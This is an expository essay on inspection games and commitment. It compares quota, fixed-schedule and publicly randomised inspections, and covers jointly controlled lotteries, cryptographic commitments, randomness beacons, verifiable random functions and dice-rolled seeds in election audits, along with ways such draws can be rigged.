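Each employee still faces a 0.25 probability of inspection and works. The employer makes 100 × 40 − 300 = 3,700, or 37 per employee, which is the full value of commitment. The bound of 28 does not apply because the employer no longer has to be indifferent between inspecting more and inspecting less. It carries out 25 inspections every day and only has to be indifferent about which 25 employees it picks.

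Skipping an inspection now saves nothing, because the employer has already paid for it. Even if the employer could get the money back, the missing inspection would show in the published count. If skipping all 25 saved 300 but reduced the employer's profit to 2,000 a day from then on, a discount factor of 0.15 would be enough to deter the employer, compared with 0.6 for the employer that inspected everyone.

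A fixed quota also makes the count much easier to interpret. With a quota of 25 inspections a day, a count of 24 proves that the employer broke its promise. If the employer instead drew separately for each employee, an honest draw would average 25 inspections a day, but anything from 17 to 33 would be unremarkable.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, studies a listener in a similar position, who must decide whether to grant a speaker's request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check just one. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the listener doesn't have to commit in advance to the best rule for what to check and when to say yes, because the listener is willing to follow it even after hearing the speaker. But the check is free, so, as with a prepaid quota, skipping it saves nothing.

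Yim (2009), in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, asks how much money an inspector must set aside to audit people with a given probability. In his model, the inspector audits only people with a "red flag", such as a tax return reporting a low income, and cannot know in advance how many people will be flagged. If each flagged person has a separate draw, the inspector must have enough money to audit all of them. Auditing a fixed share of the flagged people requires less money, and capping the number of audits requires even less.

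Suppose a person who raises a flag is equally likely to be one of 20 or one of 60 flagged people, and deterrence requires a 0.5 chance of audit. Auditing half of them takes 10 or 30 audits, so the inspector must budget for 30. A flat quota of 15 audits gives each flagged person a 0.75 chance of audit in a group of 20 and a 0.25 chance in a group of 60, which averages 0.5. The inspector then needs only half the budget, as long as people do not know how many others have raised flags when they decide whether to cheat. Yim shows that when there are many people to inspect, a suitable rule with a ceiling needs almost the smallest budget possible.

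A quota of audits for flagged people has the same weakness as the limited audit budget in the model by Graetz and colleagues, because each flagged person's chance of being audited falls as cheating raises the number of flags. A quota for the whole workforce avoids this problem. With 15 audits and 100 flags, each flagged person's chance is only 0.15.

Public budgets come fairly close to prepayment. Yim reports that Congress gave the IRS about $10.0 billion for 2005 and $10.5 billion for 2006, and later took back unspent balances of $80.6 million and $104.6 million, about 1% of each budget. An agency that has to return unspent money gains little by skipping audits to save it, although its staff might still skip them to work less or to spend the money on something else.

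### What the counts leave out

An employer can still target particular employees under a quota, but publishing names as well as totals would quickly expose one that inspected only the 50 employees it trusted least. After 20 days, 50 of its 100 employees would never have been inspected, compared with an average of 0.3 under honest draws. Publishing the names afterwards would not help anyone predict the next day's inspections, because each day has a new draw, but employees may object to the loss of privacy.

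Names are less useful against small favours. If a manager always spares one friend, it takes 27 days before the chance that an honest draw would have left at least one person uninspected falls below 5%. If the manager inspects the friend less often instead, an observer needs even longer and may not know whom to watch. A list of names also doesn't show how thoroughly the inspector looked.

Wagner and Knoepfle's main model supports predictable inspections, but they suggest that an inspector without commitment could use randomness by sampling from a large pool. In their example, the inspector visits a fixed number of firms at each of many dates and publishes the results. Because the total is fixed, any firm can see if the inspector slackens, but each firm is still visited at random. They point to real records that could serve this purpose. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database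 listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, publishes roughly 100 to 300 inspection reports a year.

They add that the method is much less reliable in an industry with only a few large firms, such as aircraft manufacturing. The employer's game shows how badly it can fail with a single employee. Suppose the employer promises one inspection in every four days, picks the day at random, and keeps its promise. The employee works until the inspection and then shirks, an average of 2.5 days of work and 1.5 of shirking. Over the four days, the employer receives 250 in output, pays 240 in wages and spends 12 on the inspection, so it loses 0.5 a day, whereas without any promise it would have made 20 a day.

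With 100 employees, the employer can carry out all 25 inspections before anyone learns who was picked. With one employee, it can fix the number of inspections only over several days, and once inspected, the employee knows that the remaining days are safe.

### How inspectors without commitment behave over time

What an inspector publishes also matters. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, modelled a long-lived regulator that faces a new firm in each period and gains from catching offenders. The public sees convictions but not inspections that find nothing. In the basic version, past convictions have no effect on later offending, so each period plays out like a single inspection game and reputation adds no deterrence. This is a problem for an employer that publishes only the shirkers it catches, because if its inspections deter everyone, it will have nothing to publish.

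The result changes if starting to inspect costs extra, for example because the regulator has to hire specialists. An active regulator is then more willing to continue than an idle one is to start. If starting again cost the employer an extra 6, an employee who looked only at the current day would shirk with probability 12/60 = 0.2 when the employer was known to be active and 18/60 = 0.3 when it was known to be idle. In the full model, a conviction shows that the regulator is active, so offending drops. As time passes without another conviction, firms become less sure that the regulator is still inspecting, and offending returns to its earlier level.

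Dilmé and Garrett cite several studies that fit this pattern. Bread makers reduced their mark-ups after prosecutions for price fixing, and paper mills polluted less after the authorities fined nearby mills. These cases suggest that visible enforcement can deter for a time, but they do not show that the inspectors kept to any announced odds.

Inspectors may also have good reason to relax after an inspection. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) consider someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust another party, such as a donor giving aid to a government. The government's quality depends on its effort but changes only gradually, and the donor learns about it only through costly inspections. The donor cannot commit to future inspections or payments.

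They found that a break in oversight follows every inspection. A donor that has just found good quality would learn little from inspecting again, because the quality is unlikely to have deteriorated yet. The recipient makes no effort during the break, and trust slowly declines until the donor starts to inspect at random. After a bad result, the relationship may break down, or the recipient may work to regain trust, in which case the donor inspects at a predictable time to confirm the improvement.

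Achim and Knoepfle give a real example of such breaks, the US workplace safety regulator's minimum of two years between inspections. They also find that cheaper inspections can make matters worse, because a recipient that expects too many of them gets less out of the relationship and may stop making an effort.

Their model is a poor guide to an employer that inspects to protect its reputation. It assumes that behaviour depends only on the current level of trust, so the recipient cannot punish the donor for missing an inspection, and the donor inspects only to learn something. An employer that inspected every day to protect its record would not pause after an inspection, but one whose employees ignored the record might well do so, and the day after an inspection would then be the safest time to shirk.

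## The case for inspecting on a predictable schedule

An employer that cannot prove that its draws are honest could inspect on a fixed schedule instead. If it promises to inspect on the first Monday of every quarter, the employee knows by Tuesday whether it kept its word. An employee watching private draws might need hundreds of rounds to tell whether the employer was cheating. Wagner and Knoepfle develop this argument in *Relational Enforcement* and conclude that an employer that cannot commit to an inspection policy gains nothing by making its inspection dates random.

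An employee who knows the inspection date can shirk until then. In the daily game, this is reason enough to reject a predictable schedule. If the employer announces that it will inspect every fourth day, the employee works on that day and shirks on the other three, and the employer loses an average of 38 a day. Wagner and Knoepfle therefore study work whose results last, so that an inspection reveals something about the months before it.

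### Work whose results last

Suppose the employee has to keep a building's fire-safety equipment in order. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the equipment is either compliant or not at any moment, and only the employee can see which. Its state can change only when a shock arrives, which happens at random, λ times a year on average. If the employee is making an effort when a shock arrives, the equipment is compliant afterwards with probability α, whatever its state before. If not, it is always non-compliant afterwards. Effort costs the employee c a year. Because α is below 1, even a diligent employee is sometimes in breach.

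The employee reports every change of state, truthfully or not. The employer can impose fines and can pay κ for an inspection that reveals the true state. An employee who quits loses B, so no punishment can be worse than B. Both sides discount the future at an annual rate r.

In the best schedule that Wagner and Knoepfle find, an employee who reports compliance pays no fines, and the employer inspects after a fixed interval, which restarts after each inspection and each return to compliance. An employee who admits a breach pays a one-off fine, then a running fine until the equipment is compliant again. The employer does not inspect during this time, since nobody gains by falsely admitting a breach. An employee whom an inspection catches falsely reporting compliance gets the maximum punishment.

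If the employer misses an inspection, the employee stops working and quits. Wagner and Knoepfle treat this as shorthand for less drastic reactions, such as a period of shirking during which the employer inspects more often to win back trust.

The one-off fine has to rise as the next inspection approaches, so that reporting late costs more than reporting at once. Otherwise an employee might hide a breach in the hope that another shock restores compliance before the inspector comes. Wagner and Knoepfle compare this with a self-policing programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which lowers the penalties for firms that disclose violations early and suspends inspections until they comply again.

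### Why random dates gain nothing

Wagner and Knoepfle's Proposition 3 concerns any equilibrium in which the employee always works and reports truthfully. Suppose the employer in such an equilibrium inspects at a random date between two and six years after the last inspection. The employer draws the date in private and could pick any date in that range, so it must be indifferent among them.

But a late inspection is cheaper in itself. At a discount rate of 10%, putting off a bill of 100 for a year saves the employer nearly 10, and the employee may report a breach in the meantime, which makes the inspection unnecessary. For the employer to be indifferent to the timing, a late inspection must have later consequences, such as more frequent inspections, that cancel the whole saving.

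The employer would therefore do equally well by always inspecting after two years. Wagner and Knoepfle call this the "most vigilant" version of the plan, in which every inspection comes at the earliest date the random plan allowed. It does not weaken the employee's incentives, because the random plan also ruled out inspections in the first two years, and the employee still had to be willing to work through them. So for every random plan, there is a predictable one that costs the employer no more. The bound of 28 in the daily game follows from similar reasoning.

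A plan with the same chance of inspection at every moment cannot be an equilibrium. It always allows an immediate inspection, so the employer would have to be as happy to inspect nonstop, at unlimited cost, as to follow the plan.

Proposition 4 shows that the employer's inability to commit restricts it only to predictable schedules. If a predictable schedule makes the employee work and report honestly, and leaves the employer better off than ending the relationship would, some equilibrium produces exactly this behaviour, because the employee notices a missed inspection immediately and can respond by no longer working. Wagner and Knoepfle therefore only have to look for the cheapest such schedule to find the employer's best equilibrium.

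Both results assume full effort and truthful reports. In the version published in 2024, which lists Wagner as Peter Achim, Wagner and Knoepfle suspect that tolerating some false reports would not make random inspections worthwhile for an employer, but they have not proved it.

### The price of predictability

If the employer could commit, it would do better to inspect at random. Wagner and Knoepfle describe a plan in which the employer inspects at a constant average rate of m times a year while the employee reports compliance. An employee in breach pays a running fine, as before, but no one-off fine.

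The rate m comes from a comparison like the one between working and shirking in the daily game. Let B̄ be the total cost of future effort and fines to an employee who is in breach and admits it, which works out at

B̄ = c(r + λ)/(λαr).

The running fine is rB̄ a year. An employee who hides the breach avoids this fine, but loses B instead of B̄ if the inspector comes. Hiding stops being worthwhile when m(B − B̄) = rB̄, so the lowest rate that keeps the employee honest is

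m = rB̄/(B − B̄).

Let r = 0.1, λ = 0.5, α = 0.9, c = 1 and B = 40. A shock then arrives every two years on average, and a diligent employee is compliant 90% of the time. B̄ is 0.6/0.045, or about 13.3, so the running fine is 1.33 a year. A liar who is caught loses a further 26.7. Dividing 1.33 by 26.7 gives m = 0.05, or one inspection every 20 years on average.

The fixed interval depends on the gap between the employee's prospects when compliant and when in breach. Effort is worthwhile only if the gap is at least c/(λα) = 2.22. To stop the employee from withholding bad news, the gap must also grow at a rate of r + λ = 0.6, which multiplies it by about 1.8 each year. The employer has to inspect once the prospects of an employee in breach have fallen to −40, because no punishment could push them lower. For the cycle to repeat, the prospects of a compliant employee must by then have returned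 to their starting value.

Both conditions hold after 4.07 years. By then the gap has grown to 2.22 × e^(0.6 × 4.07), or about 25.6, and a compliant employee's prospects have returned to −14.4, so those of an employee in breach are −40. The one-off fine for admitting a breach rises from zero just after an inspection to 2.1 after one year, 5.7 after two, 11.7 after three and 23.4 just before the next inspection.

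The employer therefore has to inspect about every four years instead of every 20. If an inspection costs 100, all future inspections together cost 163 in today's money under the fixed schedule and 46 under the random plan. The difference in cost is smaller than the difference in frequency, partly because a breach interrupts 18% of the four-year cycles before the inspection.

Wagner and Knoepfle show that no plan that keeps the employee's prospects constant in each state is cheaper than this random one (Theorem 2), and that it always costs less than the best predictable schedule (Proposition 5). They do not claim that the random plan is the best of all plans, so the extra cost of predictability could be even higher than these figures suggest.

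Most of the extra cost arises because effort just after an inspection has little effect on the result of the next one. Any shock before then wipes out that effort's effect, and the chance of no shock in 4.07 years is only 13%. With random dates, the next inspection might come the following day, so effort just after an inspection can still affect the next result. The one-off fines add to the cost by making the job less attractive, which leaves a compliant employee with 25.6 to lose from the worst punishment, compared with 28.9 under the random plan.

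The employer can inspect less often if it can threaten a heavier punishment, but this helps far more when the dates are random:

| Worst punishment, B | Average gap between random inspections | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | 2.1 years |
| 40 | 20 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 | 65 years | 6.0 years |

Rewards have a similar effect. Wagner and Knoepfle point out that an employer who could commit to a policy could avoid almost all inspection costs by offering an enormous reward for passing a very rare inspection. An employee would need even more trust to believe this promise than to believe an ordinary announcement of the odds of inspection.

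These comparisons matter only to an employer that can make its random plan credible. An employer that draws dates in private cannot achieve the 20-year average, and the four-year schedule is its cheapest way to get full effort and honest reports.

### Acts that leave nothing to inspect

A fixed schedule becomes much more expensive when the state changes quickly. With the other numbers as before and a cost of 100 per inspection:

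| Average time between shocks | Fixed interval | Cost of fixed schedule | Cost of random plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.1 years | 163 | 46 |
| 10 weeks | 10 months | 864 | 36 |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | about 7,300 | 35 |

If shocks are frequent, an employee who hides a breach has a good chance of being compliant again by the next inspection, so the employer has to inspect again soon. Under the random plan, the next inspection may come at any time, and frequent shocks help slightly because effort affects the state sooner.

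Very slow change can also make effort impossible to motivate. In the example, if shocks arrive less than about once every 26 years, effort makes so little difference that even the worst punishment is not enough to induce it.

The daily game has no persistence, since Tuesday's inspection reveals nothing about Monday's work. A predictable schedule therefore works only if it covers every day, which earns the employer 28. The same applies to speeding or taking a bribe, if these leave no trace and the offender can choose a time between inspections. A stocktake on a known date, however, will reveal theft from a storeroom unless the thief can replace the goods first.

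In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the employee cannot repair the equipment at will the night before an inspection and must wait for a lucky shock. This assumption is reasonable for a badly trained workforce or years of neglected maintenance, but much less so for a dirty kitchen or a blocked fire exit, which anyone can fix in an hour.

### Other reasons for certainty

In settings without a calendar, economists have also found that an inspector who cannot commit does best to check with certainty. Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts When Enforcement Is a Decision Variable*, study an investor who lends money to an entrepreneur and cannot see the business's earnings. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, explains that the entrepreneur first decides how much to pay. The investor then decides whether to go to court, which costs both of them money but can force a further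 payment. Before the investor decides, the two can agree to change the contract.

Suppose a contract tells an investor to sue half the time after an entrepreneur makes a low payment. The entrepreneur can offer a little more to have the lawsuit dropped, and both may gain because they save the legal costs, so the original threat isn't credible. Krasa and Villamil found that when the two sides can renegotiate like this, an ordinary debt contract is best, even if random lawsuits are possible. The entrepreneur either pays a fixed sum or defaults, and the investor always sues after a default. Everyone who avoids default pays the same amount, so the investor learns little about earnings from the payment, and the two sides have less reason to renegotiate. Villamil adds that when the two sides can commit to the original contract, random enforcement does better under certain conditions.

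The result only partly supports the employer's schedule. Some of Krasa and Villamil's entrepreneurs do default, and one of the model's conditions ensures that suing them recovers enough on average to be worth the cost. The employer, however, has to keep appointments at which it expects to find nothing wrong. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the employee's future behaviour gives the employer a reason to keep them, whereas Krasa and Villamil's parties deal with each other only once and rely on a court.

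Ahmadzadeh (2024), in *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment*, reaches a similar conclusion about a regulator that sets pollution standards for a firm with unknown costs. The regulator cannot use fines or subsidies, and the firm can refuse a standard and move elsewhere. If the regulator can commit to neither its inspections nor its standards, the regulator's best equilibrium does not include random inspections. Here too an inspection has an immediate benefit, because the regulator learns how strict a standard the firm would accept.

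Predictable dates can be best even for an inspector with full commitment. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) consider a firm that wants a reputation for quality and a regulator whose inspections make that quality public. The model has no fines or self-reports. Inspections motivate the firm and give the regulator information it values for its own sake. The regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, if motivation matters most, and at regular intervals if information matters most.

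Regular reviews suit an inspector that wants information because doubts about quality build up gradually after each inspection. If inspections were random and four years apart on average, 22% would come within a year of the previous one, when there is little new to learn, and 8% would come after a gap of more than ten years. In an earlier version of their paper, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018) describe a compromise in which the regulator keeps one list of firms it has inspected recently and another of firms it has not, and draws at random only from the second.

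Whether inspections should be predictable also depends on the kind of work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer that can commit to an inspection policy and fires anyone it catches shirking on a long project. Periodic inspections are best if effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Fire safety seems to be the second kind of work, so an employer that inspects it on fixed dates probably needs a reason other than motivating workers.

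The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires periodic inspections of aircraft. According to Wagner and Knoepfle, Varas and colleagues explain this by the value of the information that safety checks provide. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that the FAA may also need to show that it is still inspecting. Both explanations could be true, and we cannot tell which is more important just from the existence of the schedule.

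In December 2020, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board announced that it would choose more of the audits it inspects at random. Wagner and Knoepfle warn that this could weaken oversight in the long run, especially alongside looser reporting standards. But outsiders could still notice a fall in the total number of inspections as long as the board keeps publishing its inspection reports.

All these objections to randomness concern draws that the employee cannot see. Wagner and Knoepfle accept that if both sides could observe the same random signal, the employee would notice a skipped inspection as easily as under a predictable schedule. But they doubt that an inspector and a firm dealing at arm's length would go to the trouble of arranging such a signal.

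## The case for a public draw

The employer could let the employee see the draw instead of drawing lots in its office. Suppose it announces in the morning that it will inspect the day's work if the last two digits of that evening's state lottery number are 24 or lower. The employee has to work or shirk before the lottery takes place and can look up the number afterwards. If the number ends in 17 and nobody inspects, the employee knows at once that the employer broke its promise. A fixed schedule makes a broken promise just as easy to spot, but it also lets the employee know in advance which days are safe for shirking, which the lottery never does.

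This is public randomisation, meaning a draw whose result all parties can check and none can predict or control.

### What the draw has to satisfy

Nobody should be able to predict the result before the employee decides whether to work. If the lottery number were announced before work, the employee would work only on inspection days. A manager who knew the result early could also warn a friend to work when an inspection is due.

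Nobody should be able to change the result after the draw, and the employee should be able to check it without having to trust the employer.

The employer also has to commit to the odds and the list of people before the number is drawn. Otherwise, it could avoid an inspection by deciding, after seeing the number, whether "24 or lower" or "75 or higher" meant an inspection and choosing the range the number had missed. It could also reorder the list to choose whom to inspect.

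A state lottery meets these conditions only if the people who run it are honest, and insiders have rigged lottery machines. The employer and employee can avoid this risk by making the draw themselves.

### A lottery that both sides control

A jointly controlled lottery combines inputs from several parties into a draw that is fair if at least one input is random and independent of the others. The idea comes from Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns, who worked together from 1965 to 1968 on the dynamics of arms control negotiations. Their papers are collected in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

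In the employer's game, the draw could start in the morning, when the employer writes a number from 0 to 3 on a card and seals it in an envelope for the employee to keep. The employee names a number from 0 to 3, then works or shirks. At the end of the day they open the envelope together, and the employer inspects if the two numbers add up to a multiple of 4.

| | Employee names 0 | Employee names 1 | Employee names 2 | Employee names 3 |
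|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer sealed 0** | inspect | – | – | – |
| **Employer sealed 1** | – | – | – | inspect |
| **Employer sealed 2** | – | – | inspect | – |
| **Employer sealed 3** | – | inspect | – | – |

Every row and every column contains exactly one inspection. If the employee picks each of the four numbers with equal probability, the chance of an inspection is 0.25 whatever the employer has sealed. An employer that seals 1 every day, hoping to avoid inspections, still has to inspect whenever the employee names 3. Likewise, if the employer picks each number with equal probability, the employee cannot lower the chance by naming a particular number. Only one of them has to pick honestly and uniformly for the chance to be 0.25.

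The sealed envelope keeps the two inputs independent because the employer chooses before hearing the employee's number and the employee chooses without seeing the employer's. To add a safety margin, they could use numbers from 0 to 99 and inspect whenever the last two digits of the sum are below 26.

An employee who works has no strong reason to choose a lottery number at random, because they get 45 with or without an inspection. If the employee names 0 every day out of habit, the employer can avoid inspections by never sealing a 0. The old equilibrium is therefore still possible, with the employee always naming 0 and shirking one day in five, the employer sealing each number equally often, and neither able to gain by changing. The employer then averages 20, as if there were no lottery. Since the employer has the most to gain from the lottery, it should insist that the employee draw a card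 from a shuffled pack instead of choosing a number.

The lottery also fails if the two sides collude. A manager who wants to spare a friend can agree to seal 1 while the friend names 0. Adding a third number from a colleague would prevent this, as long as the colleague's number is random and the other two don't know it in advance.

The inputs don't even have to be uniform if everyone knows how they are biased. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) shows how to get any desired odds from two biased coins, even if an adversary controls one of them. Suppose each coin lands heads 60% of the time. The two sides toss both coins repeatedly and keep a score, subtracting 0.16 for two heads, subtracting 0.36 for two tails and adding 0.24 for one of each. If the adversary's coin always shows heads, the honest coin changes the score by 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × 0.24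 = 0 on average. The average change is also zero if the adversary's coin always shows tails, so no pattern of cheating can raise or lower the score on average.

They stop once the squares of the changes in the score add up to a preset total. If that total is large, the final score follows a bell curve very closely, and the employer can inspect whenever the score falls in the lowest quarter of the curve. Solan and colleagues also give a version with exact odds. A cheat can keep that version going forever, but the record will then show which coin was at fault.

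### Replacing the envelope

Paper envelopes require the two sides to meet, and a determined employee could steam one open. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) replaces the envelope with mathematics. In its example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car, but neither will trust a coin that only the other can see.

Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd, and wins if he is right. Alice then tells him x, and he computes f(x) to check that she has not switched to a different number.

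This requires a function that hides even whether x is odd, and Blum was not sure that one existed. His full protocol relies instead on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes and gives Alice the product. She picks a number, squares it, divides by the product and sends Bob the remainder. The numbers that would give this remainder fall into two equal groups, and Bob guesses which group hers is in. The remainder doesn't help him guess, and Alice cannot find a number in the other group unless she can factor his product. Blum set a five-year limit on disputes, since someone might manage to factor the product after that, but the employer's seal only has to last a day.

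Cryptographers call such a seal a commitment, although it binds its maker only to a number, not to carrying out an inspection. A modern version uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any message into a 256-bit fingerprint. The employer attaches a long random string to its number, computes the hash of the two together and sends it to the employee. Without the random string, the employee could compute the hashes of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and see which matched. After work, the employer reveals the number and the string, and the employee recomputes the hash. The employer cannot claim to have sealed a different number, because nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 hash.

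### Beacons and verifiable random functions

An employer with 100 employees would not want to run 100 of these lotteries a day. It could instead use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random values on a fixed schedule. Nobody should be able to predict or influence the values, and anyone should be able to verify them.

One current example is quicknet, a beacon on the drand network that publishes a random value every three seconds. The League of Entropy, a group of independent organisations, runs it. Each operator holds a share of a secret key, and if enough of them take part, they can produce a digital signature for each round. The random value is the hash of that signature. A smaller group can't work out the value early, and since each round has only one valid signature, even the full group can't choose the value. Anyone can check the signature with the network's public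 key.

Each morning, the employer could publish its list of employees and state that it will use the value due at 5 p.m. In the evening, a program that anyone can run would combine that value with the list and pick 25 names.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, set out a detailed protocol of this kind, called NoCherry. It addresses the reverse of the employer's problem, because the party under inspection makes the draw. The holder of a private dataset, such as the questions in a secret test for AI systems, shows an auditor a sample as evidence of the dataset's quality. The auditor cannot tell whether the holder drew the sample at random or picked the best items.

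Under NoCherry, the holder publishes a hash of every item, salted with a random string as in the employer's seal, and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A drand value that appears a few seconds later determines the sample, and the servers issue signed receipts so that anyone can check the selection afterwards. The holder can choose between a sample of fixed size and a separate draw for each item, just as the employer can choose between a daily quota of 25 and a separate draw for each employee.

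A beacon value becomes public as soon as it appears, which is a problem if the inspector has to arrive unannounced during the day. A verifiable random function solves this. Only the owner of its secret key can compute the output for a given input, and the key allows only one output for each input. The owner can also produce a proof that the output is correct, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

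The employer would publish its public key in advance and feed the 9 a.m. beacon value into the function. It would learn privately whom to inspect that day, then publish the output and the proof in the evening. Some economic models assume that this is possible. In Geffner (2026), *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, for instance, a player can publicly announce a lottery over payment schemes and privately see the result, which the model treats as verified.

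The beacon value is essential because, if the employer used only the date as its input, it could compute its inspections years ahead and keep generating keys until it found one it liked. Even with the beacon, the employer knows by 9 a.m. whom it will inspect, so a manager could tip off a friend.

Some beacons are built from verifiable random functions, including those of the Near and Algorand blockchains. Karamuk and colleagues consider both possible replacements for drand, subject to further checks. They rule out Ethereum's beacon because the last participants to contribute in each period can bias the result.

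### Ways to cheat, and how to stop them

A random draw is not enough if the employer can choose which draws count. In the envelope lottery, the employer knows the result as soon as it hears the employee's number. Suppose that whenever the result is an inspection, it can claim to have sealed the wrong card and ask for a new draw. Even one redraw a day would cut the probability of an inspection from 0.25 to 0.0625, because both draws would have to result in an inspection.

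Blum relied on a judge to force a reluctant party to finish. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) instead has the parties seal their numbers with a time lock that anyone can open after a long enough computation, so a party that refuses to open its seal can only delay the result. For the employer's game, the lock would have to last longer than the working day, so that the employee could not open it early. *RANDGENER* (2023) builds a beacon on a similar principle, using slow calculations. If many parties contribute numbers, they can also open their seals in a random order, as Lee and Gee (2025) propose in *Commit-Reveal²*, which makes it harder for a cheat to arrange to go last.

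A simpler option is for the employer to agree that an unopened envelope counts as an inspection. Refusing to open it then no longer avoids one. But a manager with a grudge could refuse in order to get an extra inspection, so refusals should also carry a penalty for the employer. With drand, the employer has no envelope to leave unopened, and the beacon keeps running even if a few operators drop out.

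A cheat can also make many draws and show only the best one. Suppose an employer picks 25 of its 100 employees, and a manager wants to spare a friend. One honest draw spares the friend 75% of the time. The beacon doesn't stop the manager from secretly preparing five versions of the list, each in a different order, so that the same beacon value gives five different selections. The chance that at least one of them spares the friend is 1 − 0.25⁵, or 99.9%. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a data holder has ten flawed items among 1,000 and must reveal 100. The chance that the sample contains no flawed items is 35% with one attempt and 88% with five hidden attempts.

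Their remedy is to name each draw in advance, such as "inspections for 12 May", and have the servers accept only one list under each name. As long as one of the required servers is honest, two competing lists cannot both get a full set of receipts. The auditor must also ask the servers directly which list they hold. Otherwise, a holder who disliked the result could blame a broken server, abandon the draw and start again under a new name. These rules do not stop someone who can keep taking new identities, but an employer cannot easily do that in front of its own staff.

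To prevent the employer from editing the list after the draw, the servers record when each list arrives and reject any that are late. The auditor has to trust that at least one server reports the time correctly. An employer could still leave a friend off the list from the start. Cryptography cannot reveal who is missing, so someone has to compare the list with an outside record such as the payroll. Publishing the names before the draw helps, because colleagues may notice an omission even if the friend keeps quiet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, does this when selecting its nominating committee, publishing the pool of candidates before the random numbers exist.

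Adding names can be as harmful as removing them. If the list included 100 invented employees, a quota of 25 inspections would give each real employee only a 12.5% chance of being inspected, half of what is needed to make them work. Karamuk and colleagues recommend that auditors treat a selected item as a failure if the holder cannot produce it, and the employer's staff could likewise treat the inspection of a non-existent colleague as a failure.

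Someone could still learn the result early. If inspections can take place after work, the employer can prevent this by using a beacon value that appears once the workday is over. The value does not exist before then unless enough of the beacon's operators collude to produce it. NoCherry servers accept a list until one second before the value is due, which leaves little room for clock error. An employer that closes its list in the morning and uses an evening value has a margin of several hours.

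### Dice in election audits

Public draws can also be entirely physical. In a risk-limiting audit, American election officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count to catch any error large enough to have changed the winner. An official who chose the ballots could avoid the miscounted ones, so several states choose them with dice.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2022) describes a draw in which staff roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times while the public watches on a livestream. The digits form a seed, the starting number from which a program generates the whole sample. In 2025 the seed was 54023377576816319259, according to the office's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The state had already chosen which contests to audit, and it publishes the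 program's source code, so anyone can enter the seed and check which ballots the officials should have pulled.

Other states use much the same procedure. In May 2026, 20 people each rolled one die at a public event in Georgia (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). Georgia repeated the event in November with randomly picked state employees (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, ten officials took turns rolling a 20-digit seed (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Texas held its first statewide audit under a new law the same month and also broadcast its dice rolls (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

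These draws satisfy the conditions fairly well. Officials count the votes before anyone can know the seed, a crowd of witnesses makes the seed hard to change, and the seed determines the sample. But viewers of a livestream cannot tell whether a die is loaded. Having 20 people roll gives less protection than it seems to, because each roll sets only one digit of the seed. Someone who controlled only the last roll could in principle try all ten remaining seeds on a laptop and choose the one that gives the most convenient sample. If two people rolled for each digit and the officials kept the last digit of the sum, one honest person in each pair would be enough to make that digit random, as in the jointly controlled lottery.

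### What publicity buys in repeated play

When the draw is public, employees can tell whether the employer skipped an inspection or the draw didn't call for one. They no longer have to distrust an employer that has done nothing wrong, so the bound of 28 on the employer's average payoff disappears.

Suppose employees work as long as the employer has carried out every inspection that the draw called for. If it ever skips one, both sides return permanently to the equilibrium worth 20 a day. On a day when the draw calls for an inspection, obeying gives the employer 28 and skipping gives it 40. Obeying preserves an average of 37 on every later day, and skipping reduces that to 20. The employer gains 12 once and loses 17 a day from then on, so it obeys if

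17δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12, so δ ≥ 12/29, or about 0.41.

When the draw comes up "no inspection", the employer has no reason to inspect anyway, because an inspection would cost 12 and would only show that the employee is working.

The employer that inspected every day needed a discount factor of 0.6 to keep its word, and it earned only 28. With a public draw, an employer earns the full value of commitment and needs less patience, because it would lose more by breaking its word. Even an employer with a 58% chance of closing down after each day would obey the draw.

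The punishment can also be much milder. If employees returned to the equilibrium worth 20 for just one day after a skipped inspection, the employer would later lose 17δ, which would deter an employer with a discount factor of at least 12/17, or about 0.71. Employees also don't have to check every draw. If they noticed only one skipped inspection in ten, and then withdrew their trust permanently, a discount factor of 0.88 would be enough.

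However, a public draw exposes an employer that ignores the result but does not punish it. If the employer hires someone for a single day and will never hire again, it can openly skip a required inspection and keep the 12. The employee can foresee this, so the employer is back to an average of 20, however good the cryptography. The same happens over a longer period if everyone knows the closing date. The employer will not inspect on the last day just to keep its promise, so it has no trust to protect on the day before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

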